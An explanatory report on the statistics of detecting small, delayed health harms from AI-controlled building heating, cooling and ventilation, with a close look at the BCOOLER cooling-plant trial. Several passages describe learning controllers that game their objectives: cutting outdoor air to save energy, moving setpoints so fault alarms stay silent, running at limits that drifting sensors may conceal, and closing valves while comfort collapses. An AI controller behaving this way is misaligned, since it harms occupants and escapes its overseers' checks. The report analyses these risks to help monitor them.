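# Detecting small, noisy and delayed harms from AI-controlled buildings and homes

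## What AI controls in a building, and what it takes to see a small harm

A building management system, or building automation system, is the network of sensors, software and motors that runs a large building's heating, cooling and ventilation, and often its hot water. In some buildings, and in some homes with networked thermostats, artificial intelligence (AI) software that has learned from data now chooses temperatures, fan speeds or airflows that engineers used to fix in advance. The usual aim is to save energy while keeping people comfortable, but these settings also affect health. Cold rooms, hot rooms, stale air and lukewarm water tanks all make some people ill, and a change in any of them could raise or lower the rate of illness by a few per cent without anyone in the building noticing. In most cases nobody yet knows whether AI control harms health or helps it. Finding out requires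 counting rare events across a great many buildings and comparing the count with the number expected without AI control, which takes far more data than most people would guess.

### Sensors, setpoints and equipment

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses the heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) of a teaching building at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada as its running example. The building has four storeys and an area of about 20,000 square metres. Ten air-handling units, which are large boxes of fans, filters and coils, control the temperature of its rooms, and one of them serves six classrooms and an office area. Inside that unit, three movable flaps called dampers set how much used air leaves the building, how much outdoor air comes in and how much indoor air recirculates.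 A fan draws the mixture through a filter and over a heating coil and a cooling coil. An electronic valve regulates the heat by changing how much hot water flows through the heating coil.

Sensors measure temperature, pressure and airflow, and in many buildings also carbon dioxide and humidity. A setpoint is the target value for a reading. One configuration in the review keeps rooms at 21 °C from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and lets them fall to about 16 °C outside those hours. The controller is the software, learned or hand-written, that compares readings with setpoints and adjusts the equipment.

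Buildings are controlled in layers. At the bottom, each control loop usually runs on proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a short formula that adjusts a valve or fan according to how far the reading is from its setpoint, how much error has built up over time, and how fast the error is changing. A supervisory layer above the loops determines the setpoints. Engineers traditionally write that layer as a set of rules or use model predictive control, which plans some hours ahead using a mathematical model of the building. *Building Automation*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, dates the move from compressed-air controls to digital, networked ones to the 1980s.

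An AI controller replaces part of this with behaviour learned from data. The main method in the review is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, gets a score for the result, and shifts toward the actions that score well. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to use it. The learning software can tune the constants inside an existing PID loop, replace the loop and move the valve directly, work jointly with model predictive control, or leave the loops alone and issue their setpoints and schedules. The pipes, fans and dampers are the same in all four arrangements.

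The last arrangement probably matters most for slow harms. A conventional fault alarm sounds when a room misses its setpoint, so it will not sound if the software lowers the setpoint and the control loops beneath it hold the room at the new value.

Designers choose what the controller is scored on, mostly energy and comfort. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), by its own account the first such comparison in an occupied house, measured energy and comfort against a constant setpoint in a month-long field test. A month in one house is enough to study an electricity bill, but it is only one-twelfth of a home-year, and studying illness may require millions of home-years, as the arithmetic below shows.

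*AI-Optimized Building Controls* (2026), a project description from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that 60% of US commercial buildings above about 4,600 square metres have an automation system, compared with only 13% of smaller ones. Without such a system, an AI controller has little to connect to. NIST also lists cost and lack of trust as obstacles to adoption. Homes are different because networked thermostats are cheap and a single company can adjust a very large number of them at once.

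### From a setting to an illness

Damper settings can affect health. Suppose the outdoor air is at −10 °C and the air returning from the rooms is at 22 °C. A mixture with 30% outdoor air is at 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 22 = 12.4 °C, so the coil must heat it by 7.6 degrees to deliver it at 20 °C. With 15% outdoor air, the mixture is at 17.2 °C and the coil adds only 2.8 degrees, which saves more than 60% of the heat. A controller whose score depends on energy use will therefore tend to close the outdoor damper as far as its limits allow in cold weather.

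Meanwhile, the substances that people, furniture and cleaning products give off build up indoors. In a well-mixed room where only ventilation removes them, the steady concentration of a substance above its outdoor level equals its emission rate divided by the flow of outdoor air, so halving the flow doubles that concentration.

People's exposure depends on the concentration and the hours they spend in it. Greater exposure makes illness more likely, but most people who breathe slightly worse air stay well, and a few fall ill who otherwise would not have. A controller that lets in less outdoor air may also benefit occupants when that air carries smoke or traffic fumes.

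The outcome delay is the time between a controller's action and the moment its harm can be observed. It is hours for heat stroke, days or weeks for many infections, and decades for lung cancer caused by radiation. When the delay is long, a controller can run in thousands of buildings, through many software updates, before the first resulting death. Until then, a learning controller gets no feedback from that death to correct its behavior.

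One way round the delay is to measure a proxy early, in place of the outcome. The concentration of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, can stand in for lung cancer, and carbon dioxide from people's breath can stand in roughly for how much of each other's air they inhale. Few buildings collect such data. Ng and Bhangar (2026) note in *From Canaries to Sensors and AI* that people spend 90% of their lives indoors but don't routinely monitor the air there. They say existing standards for indoor pollutants are largely rules about building design, with few limits on air quality once the building is in use. So a controller could move air quality some way from what the designers intended, and in many places no measurement would record it. However, Parkinson, Bhangar and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten questions concerning low-cost indoor air quality sensors* that homes and commercial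 and public buildings increasingly use sensors that cost a fraction as much as reference instruments.

### Base rate and excess harm

Take some harm, say a particular kind of hospital admission, that strikes one home in a thousand each year without any AI controller. That frequency is the base rate, which the formulas below write as b. Its unit is the home-year, one home observed for one year. A thousand homes watched for a year and a hundred homes watched for ten years both supply 1,000 home-years of exposure time. (Researchers who follow people instead of homes count person-years.)

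Now suppose the rate under the AI controller is 1.1 per 1,000 home-years. The rate ratio, which is this rate divided by the base rate, is then 1.1, and the relative excess r is 0.1, or 10%. The excess harm, meaning the harm beyond what would have occurred without the controller, is 0.1 per 1,000 home-years, or one extra case a year for every 10,000 homes.

In an apartment block with 200 homes, that comes to one extra case in fifty years. Nobody who lived or worked there could notice it. Nobody could say afterwards which case was the extra one, either, because ten of every eleven cases would have happened anyway. Attribution means establishing that a controller caused a particular harm, or a given share of harms. When the excess is this small and there is no distinctive medical trace, investigators can establish only the share.

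### Why the counts jump about

Counts of rare events vary from year to year even when nothing has changed. Each home-year has some small probability p of bringing a case. The variance of such a yes-or-no event is p(1 − p), which is very nearly p when p is small. Variances of independent events add, so N home-years have a variance of about Np. Np is also the expected number of cases, so the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about the square root of the expected count. Statisticians call this pattern the Poisson distribution.

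With an expected count of 100, the standard deviation is 10, and the count will fall between 80 and 120 in about 95 years out of 100. With an expected count of 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, which is 1% of the expected count instead of 10%. Small excesses become visible only because the standard deviation shrinks relative to the count as the count grows.

Hanley's McGill epidemiology course notes, *Comparisons of 2 Intensities* (2012), give the example of a fixed population in which 151.5 new breast cancers are expected each year. The actual yearly number will stay mainly between 125 and 175. Chance alone can therefore move the count by about a sixth in either direction, which is enough to hide a 10% excess.

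### How much exposure time a comparison needs

The false alarm rate of a statistical test for harm from a controller is the probability that the test signals an excess of harm when there is none. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects an excess of a given size when that excess exists. Researchers commonly accept a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of missing an excess of that size. The 5% usually covers both directions, so the test can detect a benefit as readily as a harm.

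These two numbers fix the amount of data. Watch two equal groups of homes (statisticians call them arms), one with the AI controller and one without, for T home-years each. The expected counts are b(1 + r)T with the controller and bT without it, so on average they differ by brT. The variance of a difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances, which makes it bT(2 + r). A two-sided 5% test signals when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. For it to signal 80% of the time, the average difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond that line, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. Hence

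brT = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(bT(2 + r)).

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives

T = 7.85 (2 + r) / (b r²),

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. The formula is a standard one. Hanley takes it from a handbook by Smith and Morrow on field trials against tropical diseases, and *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* uses it to plan vaccine trials.

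For a base rate of 1 per 1,000 home-years and a 10% excess, T is 7.85 × 2.1 / (0.001 × 0.01), or about 1.65 million home-years in each arm. If the controller doubled the rate of harm, r would be 1 and about 23,500 home-years in each arm would be enough.

| Relative excess | Expected cases in the arm without the AI controller | Home-years per arm, base rate 1 per 1,000 | Home-years per arm, base rate 1 per 100,000 |
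|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.5 | 23,500 | 2.35 million |
| 40% | 118 | 118,000 | 11.8 million |
| 20% | 431 | 431,000 | 43 million |
| 10% | 1,650 | 1.65 million | 165 million |
| 5% | 6,440 | 6.4 million | 644 million |

The second column is the most useful because it does not depend on the base rate. Detecting a 10% excess takes about 1,650 cases in the comparison arm, whatever the harm. A harm ten times rarer requires the same number of cases, but they take ten times the exposure time to accumulate. The data required grow roughly with the inverse square of the excess, so halving the excess from 10% to 5% multiplies them by 3.9, and the factor approaches four as the excess being halved gets smaller. Benefits are about as hard to detect as harms. By the same formula, detecting a 10% reduction in the rate would take about 1.49 million home-years per arm.

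Large effects are much easier to detect, and Hanley includes a famous example as an exercise. In the first four weeks of a cholera epidemic in 1850s London, John Snow counted 286 fatal attacks in the 40,046 houses supplied with water by the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and 14 in the 26,107 houses supplied by the Lambeth Company. The rate ratio was about 13, and four weeks of data were more than enough to detect it. If the dirtier water had raised deaths by only 10% over Lambeth's rate, detecting the difference in the same four weeks would have required about three million houses per company, by the formula above.

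Collecting 1.65 million home-years per arm would take about twenty months with a million homes using the AI controller and a million without it. With 100,000 of each, it would take more than sixteen years, and few software versions last that long. The formula also assumes a single test at the end. A supervisor who ran the same 5% test every month would eventually get a false alarm, so continuous monitoring needs a sequential test, which allows repeated checks as data arrive without inflating the false alarm rate.

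Measuring a proxy can require far fewer homes than these figures, because every home yields an air reading but only one in a thousand yields a case. Suppose that a controller raises the average concentration of some pollutant by 10%, and that concentrations vary between homes with a standard deviation of 60% of the average (an invented but plausible figure). The corresponding formula for averages gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.6² / 0.1², or about 565 homes per arm. But the measurement shows only a change in exposure, and how much illness follows has to be estimated from other research. If that research is wrong, or if the controller also changes something nobody is measuring, even a precise proxy misleads.

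### When nothing has happened

A company that tests a controller in a few hundred homes will very likely see no cases, but that does not show that the system is harmless. By the rule of three, if n home-years pass without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. This is because the probability of seeing zero events is e^(−m) when the expected count is m, and this probability falls to 5% when m is about 3.

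In a pilot of 500 homes over one year, at the base rate of 1 case per 1,000 home-years, the expected count is half a case. The chance of seeing no cases is 61% if the controller is harmless and 37% if it doubles the risk, so seeing none does little to distinguish the two. With no cases, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 6 per 1,000 home-years, six times the base rate. Even 3,000 home-years without a case would only show that the rate is below 1 per 1,000.

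Finding no cases can still be strong evidence if a comparison group shows that the harm is otherwise common. Hanley cites a trial of a human papillomavirus vaccine that found no persistent infections in 1,084 woman-years among vaccinated women and 41 in 1,077 woman-years among women on placebo. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.8 infections per 1,000 woman-years for the vaccinated women, compared with a rate of 38 per 1,000 on placebo.

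### An error that more homes do not shrink

The difficulty so far has been random noise, which more data can overcome. At the base rate, a company with a million homes expects 1,000 cases a year, with a standard deviation of about 32. A 10% excess adds 100 cases, more than three standard deviations, so it should show up within a year, and a comparison group seems unnecessary.

That works if the company knows the base rate exactly. Suppose its figure of 1 per 1,000 comes from national statistics and is 5% too low for these homes, perhaps because their residents are a little older. The true expected count is then 1,050, and a harmless controller appears to cause 50 extra cases. If the figure is instead 5% too high, a controller that really raises cases by 10% produces 1,045 cases, and an excess worth acting on looks like ordinary variation between years.

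More homes make this worse. In ten million homes, the company expects 10,000 cases with a standard deviation of 100, and the 5% error is 500 cases, or five standard deviations. A false alarm, which was possible with a million homes, is now close to certain, and the statistical evidence for it will look overwhelming.

Particle physicists often face this problem when they look for a few extra events on top of a background they can only estimate. *Discovery sensitivity for a counting experiment with background uncertainty* (Cowan, 2012) starts from the usual measure of how clearly a signal stands out, the expected excess divided by the square root of the expected background. When the background is uncertain, the square of that uncertainty is added under the root. If the 5% is treated as a standard deviation, the million homes give 100 / √(1,000 + 50²), or about 1.7 standard deviations instead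 of 3.2. Ten million homes give just under 2. Adding more homes can never raise the result above 2, because it approaches the 10% excess divided by the 5% uncertainty. Cowan shows that this simple formula overstates the significance when the uncertainty is large; his fuller formula gives 1.6 for one million homes and 1.9 for ten million. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* (Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, 2007) examines different ways of including such an uncertainty in the test, but no choice of method can make the background itself better known.

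A dispute about road accidents that Hanley discusses suggests that an error of 5% is quite ordinary. In 1996 the psychologist Stanley Coren compared Canadian accidents on the Monday after the spring clock change with those on the Monday before, using 1991 and 1992 data. He found 8.6% more, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% to 14.5%, and blamed the lost hour of sleep. Alex Vincent of Transport Canada then examined ten years of the same data and found no difference between the two Mondays. Hanley noticed that the earlier Monday in 1991 was Easter Monday, a holiday for many people, so the baseline was unusually low. Easter does not explain everything, since Coren had also found 7% more accidents on the Monday after the change than on the Monday a week later, and he replied to Vincent with American figures that pointed the same way. But Hanley is still right that Coren's intervals were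 too narrow, because they allowed only for Poisson scatter. Real accident counts also vary with the weather, the price of petrol, policing and the way clerks code the reports. Counts of illness vary with factors such as contagion, screening programmes and publicity. Hanley calls this extra-Poisson variation and advises researchers to expect it.

### What a comparison group does

Physicists estimate the background by counting events in a second sample where the signal should be absent. Cowan explains that if the background could take any value, one could adjust it to fit any count, and no result could rule out the absence of a signal. For buildings, the second sample is a group of similar homes without the AI controller, observed over the same period. A heat wave, a bad influenza season or a new way of coding hospital admissions affects both counts similarly, so its effect mostly cancels out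 when they are compared.

The second count also has random scatter, so with a million homes in each arm the standard deviation of the difference is about 46 instead of 32. The 100 extra cases are now 2.2 standard deviations, and the power after one year is a little under 60%. Reaching 80% power would take about 800,000 home-years under the AI controller if the base rate were perfectly known, but the comparison takes 1.65 million in each arm. The comparison is still worth making, because the added scatter shrinks in relative terms as data come in, while an error in an assumed base rate does not.

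The groups being compared have to be alike. Hanley illustrates this with a Danish study of 537,303 children. The crude rate of autism diagnoses was 1.44 times as high in vaccinated as in unvaccinated children, with a confidence interval that excluded 1. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the ratio fell to 0.92 and the apparent harm disappeared. Age probably explains much of the gap, because most of the time children spent unvaccinated was when they were babies, before doctors diagnose autism. AI controllers are likely to be installed first in newer buildings with richer and healthier occupants, so a comparison that ignored these differences would make a harmful controller look safe. Assigning controllers at random is the surest protection against this mistake.

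But a controller usually runs a whole building, so a trial has to randomize whole buildings. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the formula for that case, with an extra term for how much the underlying rate varies between buildings. Suppose the standard deviation of that rate is 25% of its mean, each building has 200 apartments, and the study runs for ten years. Detecting a 10% excess over the base rate of 1 per 1,000 then takes about 930 buildings per arm, compared with about 830 if all buildings had the same underlying rate. Longer observation reduces the number, but only to about 110 buildings per arm, because it doesn't average out the differences between buildings. An owner with twenty buildings could therefore watch them for a century without reliably detecting the excess.

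## A learning controller that ran the cooling of two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early trial of a learning controller in commercial buildings. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind ran the trial with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Their software, BCOOLER, controlled the cooling plants at two sites. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller at the first site and 13% less at the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad rollout. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues report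 no health outcomes at either site.

The plant supplies the cold water that flows through a building's cooling coils. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool this water, and a second loop of water carries their waste heat to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation removes it. (Cooling towers can also spread Legionnaires' disease, which has its own section.) Putting more power into the towers makes the second loop colder, so the chillers need less electricity. The best balance between tower power and chiller power depends on the weather, the load and the number of machines running. Trane's ordinary controller, a set of hand-written rules, kept the second loop's temperature setpoint fixed. BCOOLER varied the setpoint and set it lower on average.

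### How the software chose its settings

BCOOLER made a new decision every five minutes, in these steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were on. Engineers had picked these from 176 available ones.
2. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions. Each was a set of values for 12 control variables, including the chillers' temperature setpoints, the number of towers in use and the flow through the pumps. Every candidate had to satisfy 59 constraints on actions, for example an upper limit on a setpoint.
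3. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained sensor readings would reach in that time.
4. It discarded any candidate likely to push a reading past its limit. To be cautious, it added one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions to their average before comparing the result with the limit.
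5. It usually took the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again after adding one standard deviation. About one time in twenty it instead favoured promising actions on which the networks disagreed, because trying those produced more informative data.

Suppose a water temperature has an upper limit of 7.2 °C and the networks predict that an action would bring it to a peak of 7.0 °C. The action passes if their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, because adding that to the peak gives 7.1 °C, but it fails if the standard deviation is 0.3 °C, which gives 7.3 °C.

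The reward was the negative of the energy that the plant used in each five-minute step, and the engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data so far. Chillers wear out if they switch on and off too often, so a constraint allowed a switch only once every two hours. That required planning much further ahead than 15 minutes, so hand-written rules, rather than the networks, chose how many chillers to run.

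Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 constraints on actions but not the 24 on readings, which depend on the weather and on what people in the building do. They considered adding penalties for violations to the reward instead, but found it very hard to elicit specific penalty values. Setting a penalty for a small increase in illness would be much harder than weighing a degree of water temperature against energy use.

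### Alternating days

BCOOLER and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site. This is a good design for measuring energy because neighbouring days have similar weather. A week also has an odd number of days, so each controller runs on every day of the week once every two weeks. Both controllers serve the same building and mostly the same people, so the comparison avoids the differences between buildings that weaken trials that compare whole buildings.

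One controller's actions can carry over and affect results on the other's day. If BCOOLER left a building warm at midnight, the electricity used to remove that heat in the morning would be counted against Trane's rules. Luo and colleagues therefore dropped the two hours of data after each handover, about 8% of the total. They also sorted the remaining hours into bands of outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each band.

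Whether two hours is enough depends on how quickly the effects of earlier temperatures fade in a building. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a house for a different purpose in *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, and its ground floor has a time constant of 6.4 hours. At that rate, 73% of a temperature difference remains after two hours and only 2% after a day. Carry-over was probably smaller in the two Trane plants because thermostats pull rooms back to their setpoints, but the example shows that even the effects of heat can last longer than a two-hour gap.

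The savings look real, with some limits on how far they generalize. They were larger in cool weather and at low loads than when the machines ran near capacity. The results chart for one site covers only July to November 2021, with a pause in August. But Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so Luo and colleagues think the saving over an average plant would be larger.

Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on readings. According to the paper, BCOOLER respected them most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some limits were too tight for either controller. Engineers also noticed that Trane's rules took some actions that BCOOLER's constraints forbade, and they relaxed those constraints. So the limits used to represent comfort and safety changed during the work, depending on what engineers and building managers judged acceptable.

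### Sensor limits, and sensors that drift

The experiment accounted for comfort and safety only through limits of this kind. The paper's examples are limits on water temperature, water flow and how the chillers run. A limit on water temperature protects people indirectly, because water that is too warm can't cool a room properly, but it doesn't cover everything that affects them. For example, cooling coils also dry the air. If a controller lets the water run slightly warmer within its limit, the coils remove less moisture, and rooms could become damper unless another limit covers humidity.

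The safeguards used the same signals. The building management system checked each action before passing it on. Control went back to Trane's rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permissible action, and staff at either company could switch it off. These are sensible protections against a visible fault, but an extra hospital admission among the residents would not have triggered any of the automatic ones.

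Even the readings were not fully reliable. Each chiller has a sensor for the water leaving it, and another sensor measures the water in the shared supply pipe. When only one chiller is running, the two sensors should agree, but Luo and colleagues found that their readings drifted apart over time and jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors.

In one case the chiller's sensor read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the sensor in the pipe, where the limit was 45 °F (7.2 °C). BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F so that the pipe sensor read 45 °F. The paper presents this as a useful discovery, which it was if the pipe sensor was right. If the pipe sensor was the faulty one, the water was really at 47 °F, above its limit, while the log showed no violation. A fixed rule that set the chiller to 45 °F would have stayed within the limit by accident. A controller that learns to run right up to a limit is more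 exposed to errors in the sensor that measures it.

Sensor drift also complicates long-term monitoring. Alternating the controllers daily largely cancels it out, because both use the same sensors in the same week. Drift remains a problem when comparing one year with the next, or when following a proxy such as air quality for a decade. A recalibration could then be mistaken for an effect of the controller, or a slow real change for drift.

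The equipment also changes. Chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Luo and colleagues say that with all these changes, they could not test which parts of their algorithm mattered, because each version would have needed a long run in varied conditions. They had this difficulty even with energy use, which meters record every five minutes.

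### A quarter of one admission

Suppose, for illustration, that the mixed-use building had 2,000 regular occupants and that one relevant hospital admission normally occurs per 100 person-years. Over three months of alternating days, each controller would run for about 45 days, which is 2,000 × 45 / 365, or 247 person-years. The expected count is then about 2.5 admissions per controller. If BCOOLER raised or lowered the admission rate by 10%, the count on its days would change by about a quarter of one admission.

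No analysis can find an excess that small in counts with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The rate would have to rise more than fivefold for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, according to the power formula given earlier, which is only rough for such small numbers. Detecting a 10% excess at this base rate takes about 165,000 person-years per arm. A building with 2,000 occupants that alternates between the two arms all year supplies 1,000 person-years per arm each year, so the experiment would have to last about 165 years.

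That calculation still flatters the design. It assumes that each admission happens on the day that caused it.

### When the harm arrives on another day

A hypothetical controller doubles the rate of some illness, so each day it runs eventually causes as many extra cases as normally occur in a day. The normal rate is set at 1, and the controller alternates daily with a harmless one. The test result depends entirely on how long the extra cases take to appear.

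| Delay from the day of control to the illness | Rate on AI days | Rate on ordinary days | Apparent rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Exactly one day | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Exactly two days | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spread evenly over the next ten days | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Twenty years | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a delay of exactly one day, every extra case falls on the other controller's day, so the harmful software appears to halve the risk. The ten-day row is more realistic, since most infections have a range of incubation times. Any ten consecutive days contain five under each controller, so the risk is 50% above normal every day and the comparison shows no difference. Neither more data nor a better analysis of the same days would help, because every day has the same number of AI days in the ten before it.

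Longer turns help with moderate delays. If each controller runs for 30 days and the researchers ignore the first ten days of each turn, the remaining cases are attributed to the right controller. But the researchers lose a third of the data, and a three-month trial has only three turns, so a heat wave or an outbreak during one of them could decide the result.

Another option is to choose each day's controller at random and relate illness to the share of recent days run by the AI. Some days will follow seven AI days out of ten, and others will follow three. The share of AI days in a random ten-day window has a tenth of the variance of a plain on-or-off comparison, so the trial needs roughly ten times as much data. Neither method works for cancers that appear decades later. For those, some buildings would have to keep the controller for years while others went without it.

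Cases are also hard to find. Someone who catches an infection in the shopping centre may fall ill at home the following week and go to a hospital where the staff don't know which software was running the chillers. Residents are easier to follow than shoppers, though they spend part of their time in other buildings.

Luo and colleagues met a mild version of the delay problem. In the live experiment, they did not let BCOOLER decide the order in which the chillers start, because the timescale of that decision was too different from the rest. Operators can change the order only every few weeks, and it has to balance the machines' running hours over several weeks. The software would have had to predict weeks ahead, while its other actions needed predictions only minutes ahead. Running hours are easy to record and to attribute to a particular machine, whereas an illness that appears after two weeks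 is harder to record and to attribute.

### Effects that cross a wall

Energy researchers have found a similar error in many trials that put a learning or predictive controller in charge of a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone. If the controller lets those rooms get colder in winter, heat flows in through the walls from neighbouring rooms, whose heating makes up the loss. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) reports that only 34 of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings involved control of a whole building, and that none of the other 46 explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring zones when reporting savings.

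Khabbazi and Kircher work out the size of the error. For one controlled zone with one neighbour and slowly changing energy prices, the overstatement as a fraction of the true saving is

overstatement / true saving = (heat conductance to the neighbour) / (heat conductance to the outdoors).

In their example of five very cold days, the conductances are 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the formula predicts an overstatement of 200%. The simulated overstatement is close to that. The controlled zone appears to save $1.83, but its neighbour spends $1.21 more, so the true saving is $0.62. A room with no outside wall saves nothing, whatever its own meter shows. In their later simulation of a two-storey house over a whole winter, with a heat pump and electricity prices that vary through the day, the ground floor appears to save $103, but the house as a whole saves $62. The overstatement is smaller, at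 65%, because much of the saving comes from heating the floor in advance while electricity is cheap.

BCOOLER controlled whole cooling plants, which avoids the worst of this. But its reward counted only the plant's energy use, so it left out any extra electricity the ventilation fans used because the water was warmer. Illness can cross such boundaries too. If a controller makes infections more common on one floor, some will spread to the floors used for comparison, raising the count there too and making the controller's effect look smaller than it is.

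### Deployments and reviews in 2025 and 2026

There are still few field trials. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 peer-reviewed papers on homes and commercial buildings in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*. They found limited adoption and recommended better experiment protocols. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an older review in which only 11% of studies of learning controllers were carried out in a real building. Pritoni, Kim and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also find limited market adoption of model predictive control, even after three decades of research and field tests.

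One of the longest trials used predictive control, not a learning controller. *Implementation Lessons and Future Pathways for Scalable Model Predictive Control* describes how its developers ran it in a large office building from 2020 to 2025, and reports energy savings of 45%. Five years would be long enough to notice many delayed illnesses, but the main results are about energy and cost.

A September 2026 government evaluation was less favorable. Pachuta, Kandt and Schuetter tested supervisory control software for the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings. The software saved about 4% of energy in a building that was already efficient, and the evaluators mention challenges in keeping occupants comfortable. Their three main objectives were energy efficiency, responding to requests from the electricity grid, and managing daily peaks in demand; none concerned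 illness. The result for daily peaks was inconclusive because of "limited usable data", according to GSA's summary.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach. Since 19 September 2026, a learning controller has run in shadow mode on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel, logging the valve positions it would choose but never sending them to the equipment. The researchers say they have not yet established any effect on comfort or energy. They gave the controller no reward for using less energy than a target, because it could then score well by closing the valve while comfort collapsed.

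They plan to follow the shadow run with an active pilot that alternates days, as Luo and colleagues did. They calculate from the accuracy of their energy model at a second hotel that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. The inverse-square rule applies here as it does for illness, but energy meters give a useful reading every day.

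The second hotel also shows how a baseline from past data can be inaccurate. In December 2025 the building used 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same outdoor heat and humidity. Over a 43-day check, the baseline model's average error was 7.85%, which was above the 5% its designers allowed and about as large as the savings they hope to find. The same model predicted total energy over another 46-day period to within 0.07%, so a good match in one period is weak evidence that a baseline will be accurate in another.

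The evidence is weakest for the largest deployments, because most of the figures come from companies that sell the software. In *AI and Energy Management*, Trane Technologies claims to have saved almost 8 million kilowatt-hours across 600 Dollar Tree shops in the United States. It also claims a 42.7% cut in heating and cooling energy over four months in a 52-storey residential tower in Dubai. Trane and Amazon have also announced results from Amazon buildings, according to ACHR News' *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025).

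Some vendors use stronger designs. BrainBox AI, whose software Trane now sells, reported a randomized trial of three control modes in a press release covered by Construction Dive. ClimaMind's marketing page, *HVAC AI platform*, offers customers alternating-day tests and claims savings of 10.12% at a cooling plant for 23 buildings. These tests may well measure energy correctly, but the vendors' headline claims are about energy and emissions, not illness. An outside study in Wisconsin, Focus on Energy's *AI-Enabled HVAC Controls Field Study*, is testing two commercial products from June to December 2026 for energy savings, operational benefits and cost-effectiveness.

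Even in a deployment the size of Dollar Tree's, a small effect on health would take a long time to detect. If we also assume that each of the 600 shops has 15 staff, they would add up to 9,000 person-years each year. With 600 similar shops as a comparison group and one admission per 100 person-years, detecting a 10% excess would take about 18 years, before allowing for differences between shops.

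## Ventilation reduced to save energy, and infections indoors

BCOOLER controlled chilled water, and other equipment controlled the supply of outdoor air. Some controllers set the outdoor air supply too, and a common way to save energy is to reduce it when few people seem to be in the room, which is called demand-controlled ventilation. This changes how much of each other's breath people inhale, so it could change how many of them catch colds, influenza or COVID-19.

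In ordinary demand-controlled ventilation, a sensor measures carbon dioxide, which builds up as a room fills because people breathe it out. The controller opens the outdoor damper when the reading rises above a setpoint and closes it towards a minimum when the reading falls. *Fault Injection with Multiple Fault Patterns for Experimental Evaluation of Demand-Controlled Ventilation* describes an example building where a typical room has its own temperature, carbon dioxide and occupancy sensors, and motors for the damper and the heater.

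AI versions also try to predict when rooms will be occupied. *Smarter Buildings, Smarter Savings* (Volent and Vangilder, 2026), a conference paper, describes software that estimates occupancy from carbon dioxide, lighting sensors and the phones and laptops on the Wi-Fi network. If a conference room is usually empty on Friday afternoons, the software learns to put it on standby in advance. It also reduces the airflow to rooms it classifies as unoccupied. A pilot in two Californian buildings alternated periods with and without such a system. The estimated electricity savings were 38% in a university building and 9% in a small office, and the other reported benefits concern comfort.

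Volent and Vangilder add that many retrofits rely on thermostats and occupancy sensors because air-quality sensors cost more. Airflow in these buildings can depend on an estimate of how many people are present, without air measurements to correct that estimate.

### What carbon dioxide shows and what it misses

A seated adult breathes out roughly 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second. Dividing that rate by the outdoor airflow per person gives the steady difference between indoor and outdoor concentrations. At 10 litres per second (L/s) per person, the difference is 0.0005, or 500 parts per million (ppm).

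A carbon dioxide setpoint fixes the outdoor air per person, however many people there are. If the outdoor level is 420 ppm, raising the setpoint from 800 to 1,200 ppm raises the permitted difference between indoor and outdoor levels from 380 to 780 ppm. This cuts each person's outdoor air by about half, and few occupants would notice.

The carbon dioxide reading also gives a rough measure of how much of the indoor air people have already exhaled. Exhaled air contains about 4% carbon dioxide, or 40,000 ppm, so at 1,000 ppm indoors about 1.5% of each breath has been exhaled before, after subtracting the carbon dioxide in outdoor air. Rudnick and Milton based an infection model on this fraction, and *Performance of five dynamic models in predicting tuberculosis incidence in three prisons* applies the model to Thai prisons.

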